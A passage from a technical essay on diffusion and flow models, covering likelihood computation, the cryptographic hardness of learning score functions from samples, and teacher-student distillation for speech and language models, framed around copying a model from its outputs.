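The theorem holds even if the data has many separate modes and the network is badly wrong about inputs that the noising process almost never produces. But it requires accurate estimates at every noise level, and an energy function gives the score function only at zero noise. The theorem therefore does not help with the Ising models of Risteski and Vuong, where sampling is infeasible even for someone who knows the formula. It also assumes the estimates are already available, and learning them can be computationally hard.

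Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions*, remove the Lipschitz assumption and require only that the data have a finite average squared length. Their algorithm reaches a sampling error of δ in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/δ), compared with about 1/δ² steps in early proofs. They measure this error by comparing the averages of smooth, bounded functions, which gives a weaker distance than total variation.

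The method is a form of rejection sampling, which proposes a point and accepts it with a probability that depends on a density ratio. The logarithm w of that ratio is an integral along a path, and evaluating the score function at a random point on the path gives an estimate W of w that is correct on average. If every W lies between −B and B, the algorithm draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean 2B and computes that many estimates. It then accepts the point with probability equal to the product of (B + W)/(2B) over those estimates. On average this probability is exp(w − B). With B = 1 and w = 0.5, for example, the algorithm accepts about 61% of the time, without computing w.

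### The probability-flow equation

The same network also defines a process with no randomness after the start. Song and colleagues call it the probability flow:

dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t)

If s is exactly the score function, points that start from the data and follow this equation have the same distribution p_t at every time t as points in the random process. Running the equation forwards turns an image into noise, and running it backwards does the reverse.

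This makes the model a normalizing flow with infinitely many tiny layers, so the change-of-variables formula applies. Adding up the logarithms of the small changes in volume gives

log p₀(x(0)) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ divergence dt

The divergence measures how quickly the flow expands or shrinks a small volume around the moving point. It is the sum of the rates at which each component of the velocity changes with its own coordinate.

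For data distributed as N(0, 4), the velocity is −x + x/v_t, so the divergence is 1/v_t − 1. It starts at −0.75 and approaches zero as v_t falls to 1. Over a long noising process, its integral is ½ ln(1/4) = −ln 2 ≈ −0.693. A point at x = 0 has zero velocity, so it stays there. The standard normal density at 0 is 0.399, so the log-density of the data at 0 is ln 0.399 − ln 2 = −1.612, and the density is 0.199.

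A point that starts at x = 2 ends at 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242, so the density at x = 2 is 0.242/2 = 0.121. The simple flow x = 2z gives the same values because 2z has the distribution N(0, 4).

For an image, the divergence is the trace of J, the matrix of all the velocity's derivatives. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so computing the diagonal entries one by one would take about 3,072 passes through the network. Song and colleagues instead estimate the trace with εᵀJε, where ε is a random vector whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. This estimate equals the trace on average and takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the network.

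Suppose J has rows (1, 3) and (2, 4), so its trace is 5. If each entry of ε is randomly 1 or −1, the estimate is 10 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. The average is 5 because the off-diagonal entries cancel.

Averaging over more random vectors makes the log-density estimate as accurate as desired, apart from the numerical error of solving the equation. But exponentiating a noisy log-density estimate gives a density that is too high on average. For example, if the log-density estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the resulting density is on average 54% too high.

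The probability flow also links each image to a particular noise vector. The fixed noising process and the data distribution together determine this link, whereas a copyist cannot recover a GAN's link between noise and images from samples alone. Song and colleagues trained two networks with different numbers of layers on CIFAR-10 and encoded 16 images with both. For each image, the two noise vectors were close in every coordinate. A diffusion copy with sufficiently accurate scores could therefore turn a customer's saved noise into nearly the same image as the original model would, if both used the same noising process and generated with the probability flow.

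### Published likelihoods and what they cost

The likelihoods of diffusion models on small images are competitive with those of autoregressive models. In 2021, Song and colleagues reported these figures in bits per dimension:

| Model | Family | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow++ | normalizing flow | 3.08 | 3.86 |
| Image Transformer | autoregressive | 2.90 | 3.77 |
| Sparse Transformer | autoregressive | 2.80 | not reported |
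| ScoreFlow, their model | diffusion | 2.83 | 3.76 |

The best diffusion result on CIFAR-10 the year before was 2.99 bits per dimension. ScoreFlow improved on this partly through a better way of filling the gaps between whole-number pixel values. The earlier model added uniform noise, while ScoreFlow generates the noise with a separate flow model.

Computing each likelihood took about 550 network evaluations on CIFAR-10 and about 450 on ImageNet, and generating an image took about as many. A masked autoregressive model computes an image's likelihood in one pass. Ai, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* that leading diffusion and flow-based models still need hundreds to thousands of evaluations per likelihood. That is much less computation than the 1.6 million gradient steps per image that Wu and colleagues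 used for GANs, though the networks differ in size.

Training for likelihood also made the images slightly worse by the usual measure, FID. For one deep network, weighting the loss by g(t)² and using a technique to reduce its randomness improved the likelihood from 3.13 to 2.93 bits per dimension but worsened the FID from 3.09 to 5.34. The researchers saw no obvious difference in the images.

### The sampler and the evaluator are different models

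The random reverse process and the probability flow produce the same distribution if the network's output at every time is exactly the score function of some progressively noised distribution, and if the noising ends in the distribution from which generation starts. A trained network only approximates such a score function, so the two processes define different models.

Suppose the network's estimates for N(0, 4) are 10% too large at every noise level. Generation starts from standard normal noise at t = 3, and both processes use the same network.

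| Distribution | Variance | Density at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4.00 | 0.199 |
| Outputs of the random process | 3.34 | 0.218 |
| Outputs of the probability flow | 2.50 | 0.252 |

Someone who generates outputs with the random process but computes their density with the probability flow would report 0.252 at 0, when the actual density of those outputs there is 0.218. Errors affect the random process less in this example because fresh noise at each step partly erases earlier errors, while the probability flow accumulates them.

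The difference also appears in real models. With the network from the sampler comparison above, 1,000 steps of the probability flow gave an FID of 15.41, compared with 4.79 for the random process. Some of that gap comes from taking finite steps rather than from the scores. In *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point to a similar pattern in likelihoods. A type of diffusion model with excellent samples had a probability-flow likelihood of about 3.45 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, while a comparable type reached 3.13.

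Lu and colleagues prove that a small denoising loss does not guarantee a good likelihood for the probability flow. The loss measures how far the network is from the data's score function, but the flow's outputs have their own score function, which may differ from both. In their example, the data are single numbers from a mixture of normal distributions, and a model trained in the usual way gets the density wrong near x = −0.25. To fix this, they also train the network's derivatives to match those of the data's score function, which improved the likelihoods on CIFAR-10 while keeping the image quality high.

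No one can compute the exact likelihood of an image under the random process, but Song and colleagues derived a lower bound for it in 2021. For one of their best CIFAR-10 models, the probability flow scored 2.81 bits per dimension, where lower is better, and the bound showed only that the random process would score 2.90 or lower. The difference is about 280 bits per image, some of which may be due to a loose bound.

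### Estimating density from denoising errors

Another route to the density uses the denoising loss directly. Chewi and colleagues start from an identity, versions of which were already known, that relates the log-density of an output x₀ to its total denoising loss over all noise levels. For a long noising process it becomes

−log p(x₀) ≈ (d/2) ln(2πe) + ∫₀ᵀ ( E[‖s‖² + 2s·z/√(1 − e^(−2t))] + d ) dt

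Here s is the true score function at x_t, and E is the average over the noise z added to x₀. The expression in square brackets is the squared error from the denoising loss, minus a term that doesn't depend on s. One can therefore estimate a photograph's density without differentiating the network, by adding noise to the photograph many times, at different levels, and recording how well the network predicts the noise.

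For N(0, 4), the first term is 1.419. At x₀ = 0 the integral is 0.193, so the log-density is −1.612 and the density is 0.199, as before. At x₀ = 2 the integral is 0.693 and the density is 0.121.

With a network's estimates in place of the true score function, the formula gives essentially the lower bound for the random process. Chewi and colleagues ask how well it also approximates the true density. They assume that the true score function at zero noise is L-Lipschitz and that the average squared length of an output is at most polynomial in d. The total error of the score estimates, averaged over draws from p_t and added up over time, must be no more than about ε/√d. Their algorithm then outputs a function p̂ for which

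average over outputs x of |log p̂(x) − log p(x)| ≤ about ε

It uses about Ld²/ε² score estimates, ignoring logarithmic factors. This reduces approximate density evaluation to score estimation, so anyone who can estimate the scores can efficiently approximate the density.

The guarantee is weaker than the one Kearns and colleagues require of an evaluator. An average error of 0.01 still allows up to a tenth of the outputs to have errors of 0.1 or more, and the guarantee doesn't cover outputs that the distribution almost never produces. The values of p̂ may not add up to 1, and Chewi and colleagues leave open whether score estimates can produce a proper density. If the data lie on a surface or take only discrete values, the result applies to a slightly noised version of the data.

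The theorem also isn't a practical method. For a CIFAR-10 image and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about a billion score estimates multiplied by L, compared with the 550 network evaluations researchers used. The theorem matters in theory because accurate scores at every noise level are enough both to generate samples efficiently and to approximate probabilities, while a generator alone may not provide an efficient way to evaluate probabilities.

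### Compressed codes, guidance and few-step students

Many commercial image generators run the diffusion process on compressed codes, often called latents, instead of pixels. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model with public weights, compressed a 512-by-512-pixel image from 786,432 numbers to a code of 16,384. In these models, the probability flow gives the density of the code, not of the decoded picture. As with codec tokens, an outsider who has only the picture needs the encoder to compute a code, and may not recover the original one.

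Guidance causes a different problem. Song and colleagues show that, for outputs matching a request y, the score function is the sum of two parts:

∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log p_t(y | x)

The second part moves x towards outputs that fit the request. Guidance multiplies this part by a number w greater than 1. If w = 2, all images follow N(0, 4) and images in the requested category follow N(0, 1), the guided score function at zero noise is −x/4 + 2(−x + x/4) = −1.75x. That is the score function of a normal distribution with variance 1/1.75 = 0.57, but neither process generates this distribution, even with a perfect network and a long noising process:

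| Distribution | Variance | Density at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Category without guidance | 1.00 | 0.399 |
| Distribution matching the guided score at zero noise | 0.57 | 0.528 |
| Guided outputs of the random process | 0.44 | 0.603 |
| Guided outputs of the probability flow | 0.25 | 0.798 |

The guided scores at different noise levels are not the scores of noised versions of any single distribution, so the condition for the two processes to agree is not met. An owner who generates with the probability flow can still compute the correct density of the codes by using the guided scores in the integral. An outsider would need the request, w and the network to do the same.

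Companies also shorten generation by training a student, a second network that imitates the diffusion model in a few steps. *StAD* (2026) reviews several methods. Progressive distillation trains the student to follow the same path in fewer steps. If each round halves the number of steps, eight rounds reduce 1,024 steps to 4. Consistency models learn to skip ahead along the path.

Distillation usually makes the likelihood unavailable. The likelihood integral requires the velocity at every point along the path, but the student learns only where the path leads. The student's jumps also need not be invertible, so its likelihood may be as hard to compute as a GAN's. Ai and colleagues report that earlier methods either did not provide likelihoods or still had to integrate over the whole path. An owner who keeps the original diffusion model can use it to evaluate the student's images, but this gives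 their density under the original model, not under the student.

Ai and colleagues' own method, F2D2, gives the student an extra output that predicts the divergence. The student can then estimate a likelihood in a few steps, so sampling and likelihoods both take about 100 times fewer network evaluations. The likelihood's accuracy depends on that prediction. *StAD* also mentions a 2026 method whose few-step generators have likelihoods accurate enough for importance sampling, which would make them useful for weighting samples of molecules. The normalizing flow maps of Ruscio and colleagues avoid the problem when the network stays invertible.

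### Why text diffusion models usually give only a bound

Tokens are discrete, so a text diffusion model that works directly on them has no probability flow to integrate. The most common kind replaces tokens with masks instead of adding numerical noise. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that each token is masked independently with probability t during training, and a network learns to predict the masked ones. To generate text, the model starts with every position masked and fills them in over several steps.

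The same text can appear through many different sequences of partly masked versions, and its exact probability is a sum over all of them. *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that a text of n tokens has on the order of 2ⁿ such versions. For 100 tokens that is about 10^30. Researchers therefore use a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ average over t and masks of (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | partly masked text)

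where the sum runs over the masked positions and t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. One can estimate this by masking the text at random a number of times, with one pass through the network for each.

Take a reply of two words. With both masked, the network gives the correct first word a probability of 0.5 and the correct second word 0.1. Once it has the first word, it gives the second 0.36, and once it has the second, it gives the first 0.8. The probability of the reply depends on how the system fills in the words:

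| Procedure | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|
| First word, then second | 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 |
| Second word, then first | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| One word at a time, in random order | (0.18 + 0.08)/2 = 0.13 |
| Both words at once | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

The lower bound averages the log probabilities from the two orders, which gives a probability of √(0.18 × 0.08) = 0.12, close to the correct 0.13 for random order. If the network's predictions were fully consistent, both orders would give the same probability and the bound would be exact.

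But the bound applies only to the random, one-at-a-time procedure. A system that fills in both words at once gives this reply a probability of 0.05, less than half the lower bound. Deployed systems often fill in several tokens at once to save time, or start with the tokens they are most confident about, so the bound may not hold for their outputs.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes the bound as tight in practice and effective for evaluation and training. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says masked models have the best perplexity among diffusion models for discrete data. Such perplexities usually come from the bound, so the true values for random-order generation may be somewhat better than reported.

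An upper bound shows how far the lower bound could be from the true probability. *SPG* (2025) derives one by averaging powers of the probabilities. In the two-word example, squaring them gives √((0.18² + 0.08²)/2) = 0.139, so the random-order probability must lie between 0.12 and 0.139. The upper bound is useful when training is meant to make a bad answer less likely, because reducing the lower bound does not guarantee that the probability falls.

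A text's probability can be calculated exactly if a fixed rule decides which positions to fill next. Each text then has only one possible path, and its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step, as in an autoregressive model. *DUEL* (2026) uses this method to compute exact likelihoods under a model's own rule, for models including LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. Under a rule that always starts with the first word, the two-word reply has a probability of exactly 0.18. To repeat the calculation, an outsider needs to know the provider's rule as well as the network's predictions.

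## Why samples from a diffusion model may not reveal its score function

A diffusion copyist with sample-only access has to learn the original's scores from its outputs. Training with the denoising loss works well on photographs, but there are distributions whose scores no efficient method can learn, however many samples the copyist collects, unless some widely trusted cryptography is insecure. Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, proved this for a family called Gaussian pancakes. (This is Min Jae Song, not the Song who led the earlier work on diffusion models.)

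### A Gaussian with hidden layers

A sample from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and the distribution looks the same from every direction. A Gaussian pancakes distribution differs from it only along one secret direction, u. Along u, the values cluster around evenly spaced points, forming thin parallel layers like a stack of pancakes. The middle layers hold the most probability, and the amount in each layer falls off toward the outside as in a normal distribution.

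In one of Song's two-dimensional illustrations, the layers are 0.42 apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, in units where the plain Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1. Layers with a standard deviation of 0.25 would blur into each other.

Simple statistics do not reveal the layers. In this example, the mean along u is zero, and the variance differs from 1 by less than one part in 10^40. Looking along a direction 15 degrees from u doesn't help much either, because ordinary noise mixes into the values and blurs the layers. In 1,000 dimensions, someone would need to try more than 10^500 directions to be sure that one of them was within 15 degrees of u.

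Write z for the position of x along u. The density is

p(x) = (plain Gaussian density at x) × T(z)

where T is the density ratio between the pancakes and the plain Gaussian. The score function is then

−x + (T′(z)/T(z)) u

The first term is the score function of the plain Gaussian, and the second pushes x towards the nearest layer. At z = 0.05, just outside the centre of the middle layer, the score along u is about −20, compared with −0.05 for the plain Gaussian. Adding x to the score leaves a multiple of u, so anyone who can compute the exact scores can find the secret direction.

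### How accurate scores would expose the layers

Suppose someone receives samples that come either from a plain Gaussian or from pancakes with an unknown, randomly chosen direction. The pancakes problem is to say which, slightly more reliably than by guessing. Song proves that accurate score estimates would solve it, using this test:

1. Learn score estimates from the samples at each noise level.
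2. Draw fresh points from a plain Gaussian and average the squared difference between the estimates and −x.
3. Keep the largest of these averages over all noise levels.
4. Answer "plain Gaussian" if it is small and "pancakes" if it is large.

The noising process leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, so its score function is −x at every noise level. If the data follow a standard Gaussian, accurate estimates of the score are therefore close to −x, and the result is small.

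Suppose the data are pancakes but the result is still small. The estimates would then be accurate scores for a plain Gaussian, so a diffusion sampler using them would produce nearly plain Gaussian outputs. But the estimates are also accurate for the pancakes, so the same sampler would have to produce pancakes. It can't do both, because Song considers only pancakes whose total variation distance from the plain Gaussian exceeds 1/2. (In the example above it is about 0.51.) So the result must be large when the data are pancakes.

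The test works if the error of the estimates, over all d coordinates together, is at most a constant divided by √(log d). This limit shrinks slowly as d grows, since 1/√(log d) is 0.38 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.27 for a million. The estimates may also be very inaccurate between the layers, where the pancakes have almost no samples, so Song replaces extremely large estimates with zero before averaging.

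An efficient way to learn the scores would therefore solve the pancakes problem, and there is strong evidence that nobody can do that efficiently. Song cites Bruna and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that a solution for closely spaced layers would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2022 Gupte and colleagues connected the pancakes problem to learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from linear equations whose answers contain small errors. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on LWE. The evidence doesn't cover exponentially thin layers, which known lattice algorithms can find.

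### Enough data, but too much computation

The score formula uses only one direction and a function of one number, and Song notes that residual networks, a standard design, can approximate it efficiently. The difficulty therefore does not come from the size of the network.

Song describes a search that finds u from a polynomial number of samples, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data. For each candidate direction, the search computes every sample's position along that direction and averages T over those positions. The average is highest when the candidate is u, because the positions then fall inside the layers. Inserting the best candidate into the score formula gives accurate scores. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with d, so the search takes too long to run when d is large.

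Recovering the score function remains hard even with unlimited access to exact samples, because an efficient algorithm has time to read only a polynomial number of them.

### The same problem in Gaussian mixtures

Each sample from a Gaussian mixture is drawn from one of k normal distributions, chosen at random. Each pancake layer is roughly a normal distribution squeezed flat along u, so a mixture with enough components can approximate the stack. Chewi and colleagues show that, if LWE is hard, no algorithm can learn the scores of general mixtures to an accuracy of 1/√(d log d) in time polynomial in d and k. This holds once k is about d^c, for any fixed c above zero. If c = 1/2, 10,000 dimensions correspond to 100 components. Under a stronger assumption about LWE, the result holds with slightly more than log d components.

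The proof uses the paper's method for turning scores into approximate densities. Someone who could learn the scores could estimate the density at each sample and compare it with the plain Gaussian's, which is known exactly. A mismatch would show that the samples came from the pancakes distribution.

Song's theorem is stronger because it also rules out less accurate estimates, and Chewi and colleagues acknowledge that it implies their result. Their argument is more general, because it applies to any family of distributions whose densities are hard to approximate from samples, provided the family meets their method's conditions.

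### Scores that no efficient network can compute

Anyone who knows u can easily compute the pancake scores. *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* (Montanari and Vu, 2025) studies a distribution that is easy to sample but whose scores are probably infeasible to compute, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

A sampler for this distribution picks a vector v of n numbers in which k entries are randomly 1/√k or −1/√k and the rest are zero, then outputs the table of all products vᵢvⱼ. With n = 3 and k = 2, v might be (0.71, −0.71, 0). The table then has 0.5 and −0.5 in its top-left 2×2 block and zeros elsewhere. Computing the scores is equivalent to estimating the clean table from a noisy one. At some noise levels, the noisy table contains enough information to do this well, but researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can.

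Under this conjecture, Montanari and Vu construct efficient denoisers that achieve almost the lowest loss possible for an efficient method but generate samples far from the right distribution. They also prove that every near-optimal efficient denoiser fails to sample correctly if it handles pure noise correctly and its output changes smoothly enough with its input. In a numerical experiment, a neural network denoised better than the methods conjectured to be best for very large tables but generated poor samples.

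A low denoising loss therefore does not prove that the copy is good. But a copyist who noticed that each table comes from a single vector could train a diffusion model on the vectors, where the scores are easy to compute, and then multiply out the products to get the tables.

### Holding the weights and having samples

Suppose an owner who knows u builds a diffusion model of the pancakes and sells only its outputs. No efficient copyist can learn the scores from those outputs. Song describes such scores as privileged knowledge that samples alone do not efficiently provide. Leaked weights would help a copyist of this model more than unlimited queries, because anyone with the weights can evaluate the scores directly, detect the layers and find u.

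This gap exists only if the owner started with more than samples. An owner who trained on samples with an efficient method couldn't have learned the pancake scores either. If such a method did learn accurate scores from the training data, a copyist could apply it to the original model's outputs. It should work about as well there, provided the outputs follow the training distribution closely enough. A real copyist may lack the owner's method, captions or computing budget, but these obstacles aren't cryptographic.

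Song's theorem also doesn't rule out a copyist finding a generator that produces pancakes without using scores. Such a generator would not contradict the cryptographic assumptions, because even exact samples don't help an efficient algorithm detect the layers. Chewi and colleagues leave open whether learning a generator for Gaussian mixtures is also cryptographically hard, but Risteski and Vuong showed that it can be for Ising models.

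### Copies that pass every efficient test

A copyist who can't find the layers could output plain Gaussian noise. In the hard cases, this copy would pass every efficient test by someone who doesn't know u, because any such test that it failed would solve the pancakes problem.

The copy is still a poor match. When the layers are 0.42 apart and 0.05 thick, its forward KL divergence from the original is about 1 bit in any number of dimensions. Its density is about 3 times too low at the centre of a layer and about 900 times too high halfway between layers.

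Someone who knows u, such as the owner, can expose the copy from a few dozen outputs by counting how many lie within 0.1 of the centre of a layer. About 95% of the original's outputs do, compared with 48% of the copy's. A customer who doesn't know u would find the copy as good as the original, but the copy would be useless as an evaluator.

For other distributions, efficient tests can detect failed copies. In the Ising models of Risteski and Vuong, a tester who has the learner's training samples can check whether the digital signature hidden in an output is valid and whether the signed message is new. The outputs of any efficient learner almost always fail one of these checks.

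Risteski and Vuong contrast this with an older example from Kearns and colleagues, in which each output is n random bits followed by n bits that a secret function computes from them. If the function is pseudorandom, meaning no efficient test can tell its results from random bits, a copy that outputs 2n random bits passes every efficient test.

### Whether real images and audio behave this way

The pancakes are hard for a typical secret direction, not just for a few unlucky ones, but the family itself is artificial. For better-behaved families, researchers have proved that learning the scores is feasible, or at least that it doesn't need an enormous number of samples. Song and Chewi and colleagues review several of these results:

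- For mixtures of two round Gaussians, Shah and colleagues learn the scores efficiently with a small network.
- For mixtures with a fixed number of components, none of them too flat, Chen, Kontonis and Shah need time polynomial in d for any fixed accuracy, although the power grows quickly with the number of components.
- For equally wide round Gaussians whose centres lie in a limited number of small regions, Gatmiry and colleagues need somewhat more than polynomial time. This case includes some data close to low-dimensional surfaces.
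- For data on a low-dimensional flat subspace, Chen and colleagues show that the number of samples need not grow exponentially with the full dimension.

Mei and Wu have a similar result about the number of samples for certain graphical models, which describe the dependencies among many variables. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes some models from statistical physics where an abrupt change along the denoising path makes diffusion samplers fail, and others where diffusion samplers succeed but Langevin dynamics fails.

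Nobody has shown which of these cases photographs or recordings resemble. Song leaves open what assumptions would exclude pancakes while still describing realistic data. The noise vectors from Song and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks matched closely, which suggests that the networks had learned similar scores. But both could have missed the same hidden structure and still produced good-looking samples.

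The owner of an image or audio model could test more directly whether its outputs reveal its score function by training copies on increasing numbers of outputs and comparing their scores with the original's at every noise level. If the differences shrank steadily with a manageable increase in samples and computation, the original would resemble the well-behaved families. Some difference would remain in any case, because a trained network's scores only approximate those of its output distribution.

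If the differences stopped shrinking, the owner could train the same network directly on the original's scores. If that worked, it would show that the network was large enough and that the difficulty lay in learning from samples, as it does with Gaussian pancakes. It still wouldn't prove that learning the scores from samples was infeasible, because a better training method might succeed.

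## Copying a model that gives probabilities

If the original model can compute probabilities, a copyist can use it to check how likely it would be to produce each of the copy's outputs. Samples alone show what the original produces, but they don't directly show whether it could also produce the copy's mistakes. With probabilities, the copyist can minimize the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the copy's outputs and requires the original's log-probability for each one.

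Distillation researchers call the original the teacher and the copy the student. Usually one firm owns both and wants a smaller or faster model, but a copyist with the same access could use the same methods.

### Why reverse KL tolerates missing outputs

Suppose the original gives outcomes A, B and C the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the copy gives them (1, 0, 0). The forward KL is infinite because the copy never produces B. The reverse KL is only ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69 because it has no term for B and only penalizes the copy for producing A twice as often as the original does.

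A perfect copy has a reverse KL of zero, so a flexible copy could still lower its reverse KL by producing B. It may not learn to, because training uses samples from the copy. If the copy produces B once in a million draws, the copyist almost never looks up the probability the original gives B.

A copy may also be too simple to match the original. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this by fitting a single normal distribution to a mixture of two. If the mixture has equal parts centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, minimizing forward KL gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. Its most probable output is 0, where its density is 0.126, compared with 0.004 for the original. Minimizing reverse KL gives a copy of one part that ignores the other, with a reverse KL divergence of about 0.69.

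Someone who only wants convincing outputs may prefer the copy that ignores half the mixture. But if that copy were used for evaluation, it would give extremely low densities to half of the original model's outputs.

### Parallel WaveNet

WaveNet generates speech one amplitude value at a time, which was too slow for a voice assistant. In *Parallel WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a faster student model with a method they called probability density distillation.

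The teacher was a WaveNet that produced 24,000 values per second of sound, each with 65,536 possible levels. Listing a probability for every level would have taken too much computation, so the teacher described each value with a mixture of ten logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped curves with a simple formula. The student was a stack of inverse autoregressive flows. Such flows are slow to compute the probability of recordings they did not generate, which made maximum likelihood training on real speech impractical, so the student learned from the teacher's evaluations of the student's own recordings.

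With p for the teacher and q for the student, the reverse KL has two parts:

KL(q‖p) = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy is the average of −ln p(x) over the student's recordings, and the entropy is the average of −ln q(x). Given the earlier noise, each value the student produces follows a logistic distribution with some scale s, whose entropy is ln s + 2. The entropy of a recording is therefore the average sum of these terms, which one can compute without generating any sound. The cross-entropy takes more work:

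1. The student turns random noise into a complete recording in one pass.
2. The teacher processes that recording in one pass and gives a distribution for every value, given the values before it.
3. At each position, the training program draws several values from the student's distribution and averages −ln of their density under the teacher.
4. The program works out how the loss would change with each value in the recording, by differentiating through the teacher, and adjusts the student's weights.

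Drawing several values at each position makes the estimate much less noisy than using only the value in the recording.

The entropy term keeps the student from producing only the most probable recording. Suppose the teacher models white noise, a steady hiss in which every value is an independent standard normal number, and the student produces normal values with standard deviation s. The losses per value are:

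| s | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | −0.88 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2.11 | 0.81 |

Cross-entropy alone is lowest at s = 0, which is silence, although silence sounds nothing like hiss. When van den Oord and colleagues looked for the recordings with the highest probability under a teacher trained on speech, they also got almost complete silence.

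Even with the entropy term, the student could settle into quiet or whispered speech. The researchers added three losses to prevent this and other faults:

- The power loss compares the average power in each frequency band with that of a human recording of the same text.
- The perceptual loss compares the two recordings inside a network trained to recognize speech sounds, and penalizes bad pronunciation.
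- The contrastive loss penalizes sound that is probable under the teacher whatever the text. It subtracts 0.3 times the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution for a different, randomly chosen text.

Listeners compared the students with an older system that joined fragments of recorded speech. They preferred the student trained with KL and the power loss in 60% of comparisons and the older system in 15%. Adding the perceptual loss changed these figures to 66% and 10%. Adding the contrastive loss made no difference to preferences, although van den Oord and colleagues say it made the speech less noisy.

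On the same type of graphics processor, the teacher generated 172 values per second and the student more than 500,000. One second of speech took the teacher about 140 seconds to generate and the student less than a twentieth of a second. Listeners rated both at 4.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.19 for the older system. Google put the student into its voice assistant.

The equal ratings show that the student's speech sounded as natural as the teacher's, but not that the two distributions matched, because a student with only one intonation for each sentence could get the same rating. The power and perceptual losses also pulled the student towards human recordings and away from an exact copy of the teacher.

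### Closed-form and adversarial versions

The distance between a logistic distribution and a mixture of logistics has no simple formula, which is why Parallel WaveNet needs extra draws at every position. Ping, Peng and Chen (2018), in *ClariNet*, used a single normal distribution for each value in both models. If the student's has mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q, and the teacher's has μ_p and σ_p, then

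KL(q‖p) = ln(σ_p/σ_q) + (σ_q² − σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)²) / (2σ_p²)

The program still needs a recording from the student, but it can then compute the divergence at each position exactly.

Dividing by σ_p² causes trouble because a well-trained WaveNet's distribution for the next value often has a very small standard deviation. Suppose the means differ by 0.02 and the student's standard deviation is 0.01. If the teacher's is also 0.01, the divergence is 2, but if the teacher's is 0.001, it is about 247. Ping and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 4(ln σ_p − ln σ_q)², which quickly makes the two standard deviations similar and is zero when they match.

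Their student's speech also sounded like whispering when it was trained on KL alone, so they added a loss that compares its sound with a real recording, frame by frame. The best student averaged a rating of 4.22, compared with 4.40 for the slow model, but the margins of error were about 0.2. The student generated speech about 20 times faster than real time.

They also tried the forward KL at each position, and listeners rated that student 4.12, compared with 4.16 for the same design trained with reverse KL. The procedure as a whole was still not a forward KL method, because the recordings came from the student, and kinds of speech it never produced had no influence on training.

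In *Probability Density Distillation with Generative Adversarial Networks for High-Quality Parallel Waveform Generation*, Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019) added a discriminator trained to distinguish the student's audio from real recordings. A student trained with the KL, spectral and adversarial losses together had an average rating of 4.186, higher than its teacher's. Students trained without the KL term did poorly, even with the discriminator.

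The teacher's guidance mattered less later in training. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the KL loss once a student had started to converge, listeners preferred that student's speech in 31% of comparisons, preferred the speech of a student trained with the KL loss throughout in 23%, and had no preference in the rest. This is an improvement for a firm that wants good speech, but a student that surpasses its teacher by learning from real speech isn't a closer copy of the teacher.

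If both models are normalizing flows, the student can also learn from the teacher's internal calculations. Walton and colleagues trained small flows to match a larger flow's intermediate values at corresponding layers for the same image. On photographs of faces, this lowered the student's FID from 68.1 to 54.5, while the teacher, about eight times as large, had 37.5. On CIFAR-10, the student's FID fell only from 71.2 to 69.4. They also tried matching the images the two flows made from the same noise, but training was often unstable.

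### Token probabilities for the student's own text

The counterpart for language models is on-policy distillation. The student generates a reply, the teacher computes the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the student learns from the differences between these probabilities and its own. "On-policy" means the training text comes from the current student.

A student trained only on the teacher's replies learns to continue good text. If it makes an early mistake, it has to continue from text unlike its training examples, so more mistakes can follow. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning in which an error rate of ε on the expert's examples can lead, in the worst case, to on the order of εT² mistakes over T steps. For 1,000 tokens and an error rate of one in 1,000, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes, compared with about one if the errors were independent.

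By the chain rule, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the reverse KL of a whole reply is the sum of the reverse KLs at each token, averaged over the student's replies. Suppose the two models give these probabilities at one position:

| Token | Teacher | Student | ln(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.85 |
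| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes three ways to use them:

- Full-vocabulary distillation uses every token and computes the reverse KL exactly, which here is 0.37.
- Top-k distillation uses only the k tokens that the student considers most likely, and rescales both sets of probabilities to sum to 1. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses k = 16.
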